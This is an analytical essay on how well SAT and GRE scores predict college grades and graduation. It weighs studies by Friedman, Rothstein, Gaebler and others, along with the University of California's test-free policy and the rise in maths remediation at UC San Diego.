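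In Friedman and colleagues' table, controlling for students' backgrounds cuts the SAT coefficient by 37%. Comparing students from the same high school then leaves it almost unchanged but raises the GPA coefficient by more than half. So nearly half of the fall in the ratio of the SAT coefficient to the GPA coefficient comes from differences in how high schools grade, which is a problem with high school GPA, not the SAT. The 37% isn't all family advantage either. That step also controls for whether the student was a recruited athlete, and if athletes tend to have lower scores and lower college grades, they account for some of that 37%.

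A good part of Rothstein's case still holds. In the Ivy-Plus data, a comparison that ignores students' backgrounds overstates how much scores predict among otherwise similar students, perhaps by a third or more.

#### Equal scores, similar grades

Friedman and colleagues test fairness differently, by looking for *calibration bias*. If the SAT understated how well prepared disadvantaged students were, those students should do better in college than other students with the same score.

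If anything, test scores slightly overpredict how well students from less advantaged groups will do in college. Among students who scored 1400, those from less advantaged high schools had college GPAs 0.03 lower than the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Friedman and colleagues report in their online appendix that the gap was 0.04 for students from lower-income families, 0.07 for students whose parents hadn't been to college and 0.11 for students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups.

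These gaps are a little hard to interpret because the model also controls for high school GPA and the other background measures. It compares a student whose parents didn't attend college with others of similar income and ethnicity. Since disadvantages tend to come together, the gap between all such students and everyone else with the same score is probably wider.

#### Why both can be true

The SAT can owe much of its predictive power to family background and still predict similar grades for students from different backgrounds. The two findings are closely connected. If background didn't help predict college grades once we knew a student's score, controlling for it wouldn't change the score's coefficient. The coefficient falls because advantaged students get better grades than disadvantaged students with the same score, which is the direction of the gaps Friedman and colleagues found.

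Suppose that half the students at a college are advantaged and average 1450 on the SAT, while the other half average 1250. Within each half, scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and each additional 100 points is associated with a college GPA 0.10 higher. At the same score, advantaged students have GPAs 0.20 higher than the other students, perhaps because fewer of them need a job during term.

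A researcher who ignores background will find a slope of 0.15 grade points per 100 test points, because students with higher scores are also more likely to be advantaged. Controlling for background reduces the slope to 0.10, so a third of the apparent effect was background, as Rothstein would expect. If, among students who scored 1350, the disadvantaged ones average 3.3 in college and the advantaged ones 3.5, the researcher's single line predicts 3.4 for both. That prediction is too high for the disadvantaged students, which is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' finding that scores don't understate how well such students will do.

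The fall in the coefficient also doesn't prove that the SAT measures wealth and not preparation. Suppose a test measures preparation with some random error, and advantaged students are better prepared because they went to better schools. Among students with the same score, the advantaged ones are then more likely than the disadvantaged ones to have scored below their true level of preparation. Adding background to the regression helps correct for this error, so the score's coefficient falls even if wealth affects college grades only through preparation. The regressions can't distinguish this explanation from Rothstein's.

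Rothstein might reply that high school GPA doesn't lose predictive power in this way. But teachers largely grade students against their classmates, so GPA carries little information about differences between schools in the first place. This makes GPA a weaker proxy for advantage, but also a weaker measure of preparation if some schools teach more than others.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what colleges should reward. A college that only wanted the highest grades would favour rich applicants over poorer ones with the same scores, and almost no college will openly do that. Other colleges need to know how well scores predict grades among students from similar backgrounds. In the Ivy-Plus data, each additional 100 points on the test predicts grades about 0.10 points higher among such students, which is well below the raw figure of 0.17 but well above zero.

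A college can also take background into account when it interprets a score. David Deming, who co-wrote the careers study, argues in *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* that scores are useful as long as colleges recognise that a high one "is a much bigger accomplishment for some kids than for others". Rothstein doubts that the University of California could legally make such adjustments. He is right that an adjusted score would predict less well, but the predictive power lost is the part he says colleges shouldn't want.

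### Why the studies disagree

Friedman and colleagues observe that test scores tend to predict better, relative to high school grades, at more selective colleges. Judging by the slopes, this seems to be because high school GPA predicts much worse for students at those colleges, rather than because the SAT predicts better.

In the urban system, a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with a college GPA 0.14 points higher. Westrick, Marini and Shaw (2025), in *Pre- and Post-Covid College Readiness*, report standard deviations of 144 and 170 SAT points for two cohorts at 22 colleges. If scores vary about as much in the urban system, each additional 100 SAT points there is associated with a GPA 0.08 to 0.10 points higher, close to the 0.105 at Ivy-Plus colleges.

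The slopes for high school GPA differ greatly. The standard deviation of high school GPA at the 22 colleges was about 0.43, which would make the urban system's slope about 0.84 per point, compared with 0.097 at the Ivy-Plus colleges. The comparison is rough, because the standard deviations come from other colleges and the models have different controls. Ivy-Plus colleges also give mostly high grades, which flattens the slopes there for both test scores and high school GPA. Allowing for that would make scores look perhaps twice as predictive at Ivy-Plus colleges as in the urban system. But the difference between the high school GPA slopes is far too large to be an artefact of the conversion, since for them to match, one standard deviation of high school GPA in the urban system would have to be 3.7 points on a four-point scale.

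#### Compressed grades

This may be because nearly all applicants to elite colleges have excellent grades. The Chicago researchers could compare students with GPAs below 1.5 to students with GPAs above 3.75, whereas the Ivy-Plus plots begin at a GPA of 3.1.

A narrow range of high school grades can't be the whole explanation, because test scores at these colleges have a narrow range too. Friedman and colleagues' results imply standard deviations of about 0.28 for high school GPA and about 100 points for the SAT, both roughly two-thirds of those at Westrick and colleagues' 22 colleges. Range restriction alone also doesn't flatten a slope.

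The 4.0 ceiling could do more to weaken grades as a predictor, and Friedman and colleagues plausibly suggest that grade inflation has brought more applicants to elite colleges up to it. The evidence is weaker outside elite colleges. Westrick and colleagues, who work for the College Board, found that average high school GPA at the 22 colleges rose from 3.72 to 3.79 between the 2017 and 2021 cohorts, with the largest increases at the more selective ones. But the standard deviation barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42, so grades rose without becoming much more alike.

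It's also unclear whether Friedman and colleagues used weighted or unweighted high school GPA, because their working paper describes it as unweighted and their online appendix describes it as weighted. Both documents use a scale where an A is 4.0, so the ceiling probably applies either way.

#### Grades or graduation

The studies also examine different outcomes. Friedman and colleagues looked at first-year grades, and Allensworth and Clark looked at graduation. Joyce and colleagues looked at both in the same system, so their comparison is the most useful. They found that high school GPA was about 2.6 times as predictive as test scores for college GPA and four to six times as predictive for graduation. The choice of outcome therefore matters a good deal, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because high school GPA was the better predictor of both.

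High school GPA is probably especially good at predicting graduation because earning good grades and finishing a degree both take years of attending classes and handing in work, while the SAT takes a morning. Allensworth attributes the strength of grades to the wide range of skills and behaviours they reflect, and Friedman and colleagues also note that high school GPA partly captures attendance. At elite colleges nearly everyone graduates, so there is little variation for either measure to predict.

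This also limits the research done by the SAT's publisher, the College Board. College Board (2024) reports that the information scores add to high school GPA in predicting college GPA "remains consistent through the first four years of college", for every subgroup it examined. The College Board has an obvious financial interest in that conclusion, though the finding is believable. But the sample included only students who had a GPA for every year of the study from the college where they first enrolled. It therefore left out anyone who dropped out or transferred, the students who matter most for predicting graduation.

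Test scores also predict some career outcomes better than others. They predict who gets a job at a prestigious firm. But in *Does Better Academic Preparation Predict Teacher Workforce Outcomes?*, Goldhaber, Krieg and colleagues (2026) found that among students at three public universities in Washington State, SAT scores were not strongly related to who became a teacher, how much their pupils learned or whether they stayed in the job. University GPA did predict who became a teacher and how effective they were.

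#### Controls and selection

Adding controls has usually strengthened high school GPA as a predictor relative to test scores. It turned the SAT's lead into a tie in the California task force's data and widened GPA's lead in the urban system. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, it reduced the SAT's advantage from about four times to 2.3 times. Differences in controls therefore explain some of the variation in the size of the gaps, but not why scores predict better than GPA at the Ivy-Plus colleges and worse in the urban system.

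The remaining explanation is selection. At the imaginary college that admitted 5% of its applicants and counted grades double, the coefficient on grades vanished, and something similar could easily be happening at Ivy-Plus colleges.

The careers study by Chetty and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. It covered waitlisted applicants, many of whom went elsewhere, as well as enrolled students, and high school GPA still predicted almost nothing until the researchers compared students from the same high school. But applicants on an Ivy-Plus waiting list have already passed most of the selection, so GPA's low predictive power among them is weak evidence about the thousands whom these colleges rejected outright.

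## What happened when colleges stopped requiring scores

If test scores help admissions offices choose, colleges that stop requiring them should end up with more students who struggle. Researchers have found that graduation rates at these colleges have barely changed on average. But at the University of California, which no longer considers scores at all, students have become weaker in maths, and many professors blame the policy.

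### Colleges before and after the change

A college's graduation rate changes for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a policy's effect. Most researchers therefore use *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change at colleges that adopted a policy and subtracts the change over the same years at similar colleges that had not. The result is the policy's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

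*Untested Admissions* (Bennett, 2021) compared nearly 100 private colleges that went test-optional between 2005–06 and 2015–16 with more than 100 others that did so later. Relative to the later adopters, the early ones enrolled 3% to 4% more students with Pell Grants (federal aid for low-income students), 10% to 12% more from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, and 6% to 8% more women. A college with 50 new students a year from underrepresented groups would have gained only five or six.

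The policy changed who enrolled, at least a little. Bennett's *Test-Optional Admissions Policies and Student Success Metrics* (2026), published in the journal *Educational Researcher*, found no statistically significant change in first-year retention (the share of new students who return for a second year) or graduation within six years at colleges that went test-optional before the pandemic.

The results differed somewhat by type of college. RTI International's *Test-optional admissions policies show mixed links to graduation rates, new study finds* reports that graduation rates rose by about 2 percentage points for men, women and white students at colleges with more competitive admissions. At less competitive colleges, the rate for white students fell by about 2 points. These differences might be real, but splitting the data by selectivity, sex and race will usually produce a few significant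 results by chance. It's also hard to see how knowing less about applicants could raise a college's graduation rate, so if the increase is real, something else probably caused it, such as a change in who applied.

*Peer Institution Networks, Test-Optional Admission Policies, and STEM Major Completions* (Lewis, 2025) found that at 66 private colleges that went test-optional between 2006 and 2016, the share of graduates with degrees in science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM) fell by about 5%, which would take a college from 20% to 19%. Students admitted without scores may have struggled in STEM courses and switched, or they may never have wanted those degrees. The data cover whole colleges, so Lewis can't tell which. Lewis matched colleges using their own lists of peers, and the effect disappeared with a more standard grouping.

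*Test-Optional College Admissions* uses application data from 2018 to 2021 to describe how admissions changed when elite colleges stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic. The colleges still received plenty of applications from high scorers, but they enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially first-generation and lower-income students.

### The University of California

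The effects of the University of California's test-free policy are harder to isolate. All its campuses dropped the tests in the same year, so none could serve as a comparison, and the change coincided with the pandemic.

Applications to the University of California rose 19%, from 171,708 in 2020 to 204,079 in 2021, according to *Admission Outcomes and First- and Second-Year Performance of Freshman Cohorts* (2025), by the university's Office of the President. Rothstein finds the largest increases at Berkeley, UCLA and San Diego, the most selective campuses, as we'd expect if the tests had been discouraging people from applying.

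The task force that in 2020 advised keeping the tests warned that retention and first-year grades could fall without them. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that neither has fallen. First-year retention stayed at about 92% for students who entered between 2018 and 2022. The University of California Office of the President's *Report on Retention and Graduation Rates* (2026) puts it at a record 93%. Retention did dip for students who entered in 2020 and 2021, but the 2020 entrants had applied while scores still counted, so the pandemic is the more likely cause.

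The university's analysts also found that high school GPA has become a stronger predictor of first-year college grades since 2021. This would happen even if test scores were as informative as ever, so it doesn't show that the university didn't need them. At the imaginary college that selected on scores and grades together, high school grades had a correlation of only 0.13 with the outcome among its students, because those with lower grades had got in with higher scores. If that college ignores scores and admits the top 20% on grades alone, the correlation rises to 0.20, although grades are no more informative about applicants than before.

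The university's results have clearly worsened in maths. In September 2026, administrators told the Regents, the university's governing board, that average first-year grades had held steady since 2020 but grades in introductory maths had fallen (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements*, 2026).

### Maths at San Diego

The most alarming figures come from UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025). The campus uses a placement test, along with any scores that admitted students choose to send, to decide which maths course they should start with. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of new students whose maths was below high school level grew nearly thirtyfold, to about one in eight. More than 70% of those students were also below middle school level, or about one in twelve of everyone entering. (The first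 version of the report gave one in eight as the share below middle school level, and the working group later corrected it.)

High school maths grades only weakly predicted students' placement results, with a correlation of about 0.25. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the lowest remedial course had a perfect 4.0 average in high school maths. Of those whose maths was below middle school level, 94% had gone beyond the minimum maths courses the university requires, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus.

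Selection distorts that correlation, as usual, since San Diego rarely admits people with poor grades. Even so, an admissions office couldn't have screened out these students by looking at their maths grades. The SAT's maths section covers the algebra and geometry they were missing, so low scores would probably have identified many of them. It's hard to know how many, because the campus admitted them without asking for scores.

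Students with weak preparation also did worse in later maths courses. Among those who entered the lowest course between 2017 and 2023 and went on to the first course of the easier calculus sequence, 24% got a D or F or withdrew, compared with around 10% of students whose placement let them start with calculus. In the third course of the harder sequence, the figure was 52% for students who had started in the lowest course, though few of them reached it. This is some evidence that a maths test can predict performance in maths courses, though it isn't evidence about the SAT.

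#### How much of this did dropping the SAT cause?

The working group also blames the pandemic, grade inflation and San Diego's decision to admit more students from schools with many disadvantaged pupils. The timing suggests that decision mattered a great deal. San Diego enrolled 894 students from such schools in 2021, its first year without scores, and about 1,800 in each of the next three years. Remedial placements also began to grow rapidly in 2022.

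San Diego's maths department surveyed its counterparts at other campuses, which reported that the number of students unready for precalculus had doubled or tripled since 2019. The comparison is rough, but those campuses had all dropped the SAT too, so dropping it can't by itself explain a thirtyfold increase at San Diego.

A national decline in maths could account for much of the increase at the other campuses. Rothstein notes that the average eighth-grader today would have been at about the 35th percentile in 2013. On a bell curve, that is a fall of about 0.39 of a standard deviation. If 1% of a university's students were below some level before such a fall, about 2.6% would be below it afterwards, which is close to the increase that the other campuses reported. A rise from 1% to San Diego's 12% would require a fall three times as large.

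This calculation is rough because it assumes that university entrants declined as much as everyone else, and because some of the national decline came before 2019. Dropping the scores may therefore have done some harm at every campus. It may have done more at San Diego, which lost the test just before it admitted many more students from schools it knew less well. A common test is more useful for judging such students. The effects of the two changes may therefore be impossible to separate.

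### The faculty letters and the Regents

In May 2026, professors published an open letter asking the university to require an SAT or ACT maths score from STEM applicants, starting with the 2027–28 admissions cycle. Mouchawar (2026) reported more than 600 signers, and KQED later counted more than 2,300. A June letter from humanities and social science professors asked the university to consider bringing back the verbal sections as well. The two letters have about 3,000 signers, some of them retired. The university has about 26,000 faculty.

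The case for the verbal sections looks weaker, at least at San Diego. About 19% of domestic first-year students there needed extra writing courses in 2024, roughly the same as in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the campus changed its writing assessment between those years. But the SAT also tests reading and writing, so if dropping it were the main problem, we'd expect a clearer decline in writing.

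Rothstein replies to the professors that preparation has declined nationwide, so the university's admissions policy can't be the cause. In a 2023 national survey, three-quarters of faculty said first-year students were arriving with weaker skills in areas such as critical thinking and close reading. The US average on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, has fallen 22 points since 2009, and the average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has fallen 20. Rothstein also points to the University of Southern California, where precalculus enrolment has doubled in a few years.

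The school test results are good evidence for a national decline, because they come from pupils who have not yet been through college admissions. The Southern California example is much weaker evidence, because that university is test-optional and so has less information about its applicants than if it required scores. A national decline also doesn't rule out an additional effect at the University of California. If anything, knowing which applicants can do algebra becomes more useful when fewer of them can.

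Some STEM professors argue that the pandemic would have lowered everyone's performance, but they now see more students at both extremes and fewer in the middle. In Open Campus' *Should UC bring back the SAT for admissions* (2026), Rothstein answers that when the pandemic left students on their own, "some kids did well" and others didn't. That seems right. School closures could easily have widened the gap between students, so we can't tell from the shape of the grade curve which explanation is correct.

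Rothstein and John Friedman presented evidence to the Regents in November 2026 (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026). Friedman said that students with strong high school grades and low scores are more likely to struggle in college, and that gaps in scores between groups reflect unequal schools and environments, not bias in the test. Rothstein repeated the objection about family background. Friedman's evidence came from Ivy-Plus colleges. The pattern may well extend to California, since many students in San Diego's remedial classes have strong grades and weak maths, but results from elite colleges don't always apply elsewhere, as Joyce and colleagues found in a large urban system.

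Rothstein also told the Regents that between 2019 and 2025 the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. The university's analysts, who studied all campuses up to 2023, thought any such increase was probably part of a longer trend. Rothstein replies that at most selective campuses the share rose abruptly in 2021. At Berkeley it rose a year earlier, after the admissions director had moved scores to the end of the form that application readers see. That fits Rothstein's explanation, though the director changed other things at the same time.

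The Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, is due to recommend by June 2027 whether to bring the tests back. The Regents would then have to vote on any change, according to *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions*, and nobody applying for fall 2027 will need a score.

### Applicants who withhold their scores

At test-optional colleges, low scorers tend to withhold their scores. Lewis cites a study of one selective college where the average admitted student who submitted a score was at the 90th percentile of test-takers, and the average one who didn't was at the 67th.

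Applicants can also misjudge whether to report their scores. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) studied an elite college that Rothstein identifies as Dartmouth. High-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds had a 2.9% chance of admission if they withheld their scores and a 10.2% chance if they reported them. Among high-achieving first-generation applicants, reporting a score multiplied the chance by 2.4. The researchers attribute this to elite colleges judging scores in the context of an applicant's background. A student from a struggling school may withhold a score that looks poor beside the college's published average but would have impressed the admissions office.

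Rothstein objects that this counts only the disadvantaged applicants who lost out. Others had low scores, withheld them and got in, which is the purpose of the policy. Rothstein estimates both effects using figures from the study. The table applies those estimates to an invented group of 400 disadvantaged applicants.

| | Higher scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 300 |
| Number who withhold scores | 40 | 240 |
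| Effect of withholding on chance of admission | −4 points | +1 point |
| Change in number admitted | −1.6 | +2.4 |

On these figures, the test-optional policy gets slightly more disadvantaged applicants into Dartmouth than a requirement would. (The 4 points is less than the gap between 2.9% and 10.2%, which may describe a narrower group.)

The estimate is fragile, though. Rothstein inferred from the study's standard errors that low scorers outnumber higher scorers by more than three to one, and says that the researchers declined to provide a more precise calculation. With a ratio of three to one, the result reverses if withholding raises a low scorer's chances by less than about 0.7 points. The objection is also compatible with the original finding, because a policy can admit more disadvantaged students and still turn away some of the best prepared among them. Sacerdote and colleagues found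 that scores predicted first-year grades equally well across income groups at this college, so replacing high scorers with low scorers would be expected to lower grades.

#### UT Austin

When the University of Texas at Austin brought back its test requirement, it compared students who had submitted scores with those who hadn't. In the announcement, UT Austin (2024) estimated that around 90% or more of its roughly 73,000 applicants for fall 2024 had taken a test, but only 42% asked the university to consider their scores. The median SAT score was 1420 among those who asked and 1160 among those who didn't. Among 9,217 first-year students who enrolled in 2023, those who had submitted scores earned first-semester GPAs 0.86 points higher, after adjusting for class rank, high school GPA and other factors. They were also 55% less likely to have a GPA below 2.0.

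A GPA gap of 0.86 is very large, and test scores alone probably don't explain it. At Ivy-Plus colleges and in the urban system, a 100-point difference in SAT scores was associated with a difference of roughly 0.1 in college GPA among otherwise similar students. At that rate, the 260 points between the two medians would correspond to a GPA difference of about 0.26. The medians describe applicants from a different year, so the score gap among enrolled students may have been larger or smaller.

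Some of the excess may be real. UT Austin automatically admits Texas applicants near the top of their high school class, whatever their scores. Low scorers there didn't all need a hidden strength to get in, so the university's data may be less distorted by selection than data from elite colleges. But students who chose to submit scores may also have had other advantages that help in college, such as good advice or care with the application. The comparison therefore shows that UT Austin's non-submitters did much worse, but not how much of the difference their scores would have predicted. Students admitted to Ivy-Plus colleges without scores fell behind by far less.

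### How graduation rates can hold steady

Graduation rates hardly changed even though non-submitters tend to get lower grades, partly because the policy affects only a minority of places. Nearly a quarter of students at Lewis's 66 colleges didn't submit a score, and many of them would have got in anyway. Suppose that 10 students in every 100 take places that would have gone to others under a requirement, and that their chance of graduating is 75%, compared with 85% for those they replaced. The college's graduation rate falls by one percentage point. Bennett's significant results were changes of about 2 points, so a study like that could easily miss an effect of this size, even though a 10-point difference between applicants would matter to an admissions office.

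Colleges also adapt their support to the students they enroll. The University of California credits its record retention to advising, student support and redesigned introductory courses, some of which relied on funding that has since ended. UT Austin began using test scores and other data in 2012 to decide which students needed help, and its four-year graduation rate rose from 52% to 74.5% between 2013 and 2023. If that help works, more low scorers graduate and the correlation between scores and graduation weakens. A researcher might then conclude that the scores were uninformative, even though the university had used them to identify and help students who were likely to fail.

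Students who would fail in one subject can often graduate in another, so the decline in STEM degrees that Lewis found would not show up in a graduation rate. The San Diego working group says that few, if any, students who started in the lowest maths course have completed an engineering degree, but they can still graduate in something else. Average grades can also hide a decline, because professors who grade students against their classmates will give a weaker class about the same number of As.

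A larger applicant pool can also make up for some of the lost information, though perhaps not much. When the imaginary college uses both scores and grades, its students do about 0.8 of a standard deviation better than the average applicant. With grades alone, that advantage falls to 0.56. If the college then gets 19% more applicants of the same quality and adds no places, the advantage rises to 0.60. The University of California had a similar percentage increase in applicants, but it also admitted 11% more students that year, so it became only slightly more selective.

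Steady graduation rates suggest that dropping the requirement did no great damage, which is reassuring for a college deciding on its policy. But they don't show whether a score would have helped the college choose between two applicants.

California is an unusually good place to study that question. Its public schools give every 11th-grader a standardized test called Smarter Balanced, which the Academic Senate is considering as an alternative to the SAT. Rothstein cites 2019 research that found it predicts college performance as well as the SAT does. Applicants from those schools can't choose to skip the test, and the university has admitted students since 2021 without using it. Researchers could match the scores to college grades and compare students with the same high school record. Selection and withholding would distort the results much less than in any of the studies above.

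## Better predictions do not always mean better decisions

An admissions office can know exactly how well a test score predicts grades and still not know how much the score would improve its choice of students. That depends on whether the office would admit different students if it used the score, and how much better those students would do. Gaebler and colleagues estimated both for the public policy master's programme. GRE scores greatly improved their forecasts of students' grades, but using those forecasts to choose the class raised its average grade only slightly.

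### Choosing the class twice

The outcome was again the average grade in the required statistics and economics courses. Only 2,159 of the 13,092 applicants had enrolled, so the researchers *imputed* grades for the rest from the enrolled students' results. They repeated this 200 times to account for uncertainty in the imputed grades.

They then ranked the applicants by predicted grade, once without GRE scores and once with them, and simulated admitting the top 20% each time. The table shows the results for four versions of the application file.

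| Information besides the GRE | R² without → with GRE | Class average without → with GRE | Gain in grade points | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | 0.075 → 0.309 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.108 | 20.1% |
| GPA and college quality | 0.183 → 0.349 | 3.58 → 3.63 | 0.051 | 13.4% |
| The above and full transcripts | 0.239 → 0.360 | 3.61 → 3.64 | 0.032 | 10.7% |
| The above, letters, resumes and essays | 0.239 → 0.350 | 3.62 → 3.64 | 0.028 | 9.5% |

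The second row shows the paper's central result. Adding GRE scores to GPA and college quality nearly doubled R², but raised the average grade of the admitted class only from 3.58 to 3.63. With the full file, the gain was about half as large.

The information that made up for the missing GRE scores came mostly from transcripts, since letters, resumes and essays didn't raise R² further. Using only GPA and GRE scores also produced a class average of 3.62, the same as using the full file without the GRE. So the programme could do without the test only by extracting hundreds of details from each application.

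### Why most decisions stay the same

An admissions decision has only two outcomes, so a better forecast changes the decision only if it moves the applicant across the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a predicted grade of 3.50, and seeing GRE scores lowers one applicant's forecast from 3.80 to 3.65 and raises another's from 3.10 to 3.30. Both forecasts may have become much more accurate, which raises R², but the office still admits the first applicant and rejects the second. The applicants whose outcomes do change tend to be near the cut-off. If one falls from 3.53 to 3.46 and another rises from 3.47 to 3.54, the office swaps two people whose new predicted grades differ by 0.08.

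The 13.4% figure makes the decisions look a little more stable than they are. When a college rejects 80% of its applicants, two unrelated rankings would lead to different decisions for only 32% of them. The 13.4% also includes both the applicants who gain a place and those who lose one. Each group is 6.7% of applicants, which is a third of the admitted class.

In its response to the study, City Journal similarly noted that the swapped students must differ by more than the class averages do. If replacing a third of the class raises its average by 0.051, the new students' grades must average about 0.15 higher than those of the students they replaced. This is roughly the difference between a B+ and an A− in one of the two courses, which is modest, but some admissions offices would care about it.

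### A formula for the gain

Gaebler and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain in the class's average grade:

gain = σ(ρ₁ − ρ₀) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

Here p is the share of applicants admitted, and σ is the standard deviation of grades among all applicants. The correlation between predicted and actual grades is ρ₀ without the GRE and ρ₁ with it. These correlations are the square roots of the R² figures.

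The last factor is how far the average admitted applicant's forecast is above the average for all applicants, measured in standard deviations of the forecasts. Φ⁻¹(p) gives the position of the cut-off on a bell curve, and φ is the height of the curve there. The factor is about 1.4 if the college admits 20% of applicants and about 2.1 if it admits 5%.

But forecasts are imperfect, so students whose forecasts are one standard deviation above average can be expected to earn grades only ρ standard deviations above average. A class chosen from the top 20% of forecasts will therefore beat the average applicant by 1.4 × ρ standard deviations. Multiplying by σ converts this to grade points, and subtracting the result without the GRE from the result with it gives the formula. The same reasoning produced the imaginary college's advantages of 0.8 and 0.56 of a standard deviation.

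#### Checking it against the simulation

The paper does not state σ directly, but the researchers equate a gain of 0.028 grade points with 0.09 of a standard deviation, which implies a σ of about 0.31. The average forecasting errors in their appendix imply nearly the same value.

Adding the GRE to a model with GPA and college quality raises the correlation from 0.43 to 0.59. At an admission rate of 20%, the formula gives a gain of 0.31 × 0.16 × 1.4, or about 0.07 grade points. The simulated gain was 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.070. With the full file, the formula gives 0.045 and the simulation 0.028. The researchers describe the match as good, but with this value of σ the formula overstates the gain by 40% to 60%. One likely reason is that the formula assumes predicted and actual grades follow bell curves, whereas real grades stop at an A and take only a few values.

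At an admission rate of 5%, the formula gives a gain of about 0.10, which is about 50% more than at 20%. The researchers therefore suggest that scores may matter more at highly selective colleges. But their simulations with the full file don't show this pattern. The gain was 0.027 when they admitted 10% of applicants, and 0.028 when they admitted 20% or 30%. The estimate for 10% is uncertain enough to be compatible with the increase the formula predicts, so the suggestion could still be right. At the other extreme, a college that admits everyone gains nothing from any predictor, however accurate.

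#### Is the gain small?

Part of the contrast between the large rise in R² and the small rise in grades comes from using R². Oh and Le (2024) point out in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* that a selection method's usefulness is proportional to its correlation with the outcome, not to R², the square of that correlation. A test with a correlation of 0.40 is twice as useful as one with 0.20, but its R² is four times as high. In the GRE study, R² rose by 91% while the correlation rose by 38%.

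A rise of 38% is still substantial, and psychologists who study hiring have used almost the same formula to argue that better selection is extremely valuable. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) uses a method from 1949 that multiplies the improvement in the correlation by the standard deviation of job performance and by the average test score of those hired. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of output in skilled jobs is 32% of average output. If a firm hired 20% of its applicants and improved its forecasts as much as the GRE did here, its skilled workers would produce about 7% more. They write that a gain of 9% might decide whether a firm succeeds or goes bankrupt.

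So the same improvement in prediction can mean a gain of 7% of a firm's output or of 0.07 of a grade point. The gain looks small in the GRE study partly because grades in this programme don't vary much. Whether it really is small depends on how much a difference in grades matters.

### Would a real admissions office do as well?

The study covers a single graduate programme. The researchers note that college applicants may be harder to tell apart without scores, because so many have nearly perfect high school grades. But high school transcripts also list maths, science and advanced courses, which could replace some of the information in SAT scores.

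About five-sixths of the grades in the simulation are imputed. If the low scorers whom the programme admitted had strengths missing from the data, the true gain from the GRE is larger. The researchers reply that hidden differences would change their conclusion only if they affected the forecasts with the GRE quite differently from those without it. They also repeated the analysis using only enrolled students, whose grades they knew. The gain was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero, but the programme had already selected those students.

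A bigger problem with applying the result is that statistical models did the selecting, using 396 measurements that language models produced from each file. Many colleges would struggle to copy this method. The researchers accept that human readers without such tools might admit weaker classes if they lost the scores. City Journal doubts that admissions offices would try to replace scores with equally good academic measures, since many dropped the tests under political pressure or out of concern about racial demographics.

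The study also compares its models' choices with human decisions. The researchers scored applicants on academics, leadership, service and receptiveness, using a version of the programme's rubric with a scale from 4 to 20. The classes the models chose averaged 15.7 with the GRE and 15.5 without it. (An appendix table puts both averages about half a point higher, with the same gap.) The applicants the programme admitted averaged 14.9, although its staff had seen their GRE scores. This suggests that using information consistently can matter more than having one extra score. But the models chose applicants to maximise this measure, and the staff may have valued things it leaves out.

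Another argument for tests doesn't depend on how well they predict. Sharad Goel, one of the study's authors, had earlier argued that rich application data could replace the SAT. Deming replied in *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* that it might, but that using it this way could be unfair. A model might favour applicants who got As in college courses they took during high school. Some high schools don't offer that option, but a college can require every applicant to take the same test.

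In the GRE simulation, using the full file without the test didn't noticeably hurt applicants from lower-ranked institutions. The classes chosen with and without the GRE had nearly the same mix of undergraduate institutions, races and international students, though the class chosen with it had slightly more men. A class chosen with perfect forecasts would have had about twice as many students from the lowest-ranked fifth of institutions, but adding the GRE did little to close that gap. This is some reassurance on Deming's point, but everyone in this pool had already been to college, so the result may not hold for high school students.

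### When the average is the wrong measure

A class average can stay about the same while the number of students who fail changes a lot. That matters if a test is meant to prevent rare, severe failures, whether the decision is to admit a student or release an AI model.

Suppose a college chooses 1,000 students by their high school grades. Of these, 980 will have an average college GPA of 3.5, and the other 20 will fail most of their courses and average 1.0. The class average is 3.45. A test of basic maths flags 50 students, including 15 of the 20 who would fail. The college replaces those 50 with other applicants, of whom one will fail and the rest will average 3.5.

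The maths test cuts the number of failing students from 20 to 6 and raises the class average from 3.45 to 3.485. That gain of 0.035 is about the size of the gains in the GRE study. A different test could raise the average by the same amount by replacing 100 students who would average 3.3 with 100 who would average 3.65, while leaving all 20 failing students in the class. The maths test is far better than this one if failing means losing a year and taking on debt for nothing, even though both raise the average equally.

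The correlation can also obscure this difference. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) presents two constructed data sets in which a test correlated at 0.65 with performance and led to the same share of correct decisions. In the first, almost everyone who passed the test did well, but many people it screened out would have done well too. In the second, the test screened out almost nobody who would have succeeded, but many who passed went on to fail. A selector should prefer the first result when failure does great harm, and the second when failure does little harm and success brings a large benefit.

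Gaebler and colleagues say that a main reason the policy programme required the GRE was to ensure that students were ready for statistics and economics, so preventing failures was close to the test's real purpose. When they simulated choosing applicants by their chance of earning at least a B in every first-year quantitative course, about 97% of the class met that standard with or without the GRE. The estimated improvement from using it was 0.6 percentage points. Because only about 3% fell short, that could mean a fifth fewer failures, but the confidence interval runs from slightly more failures to roughly half as many. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the GRE is much use for preventing failures.

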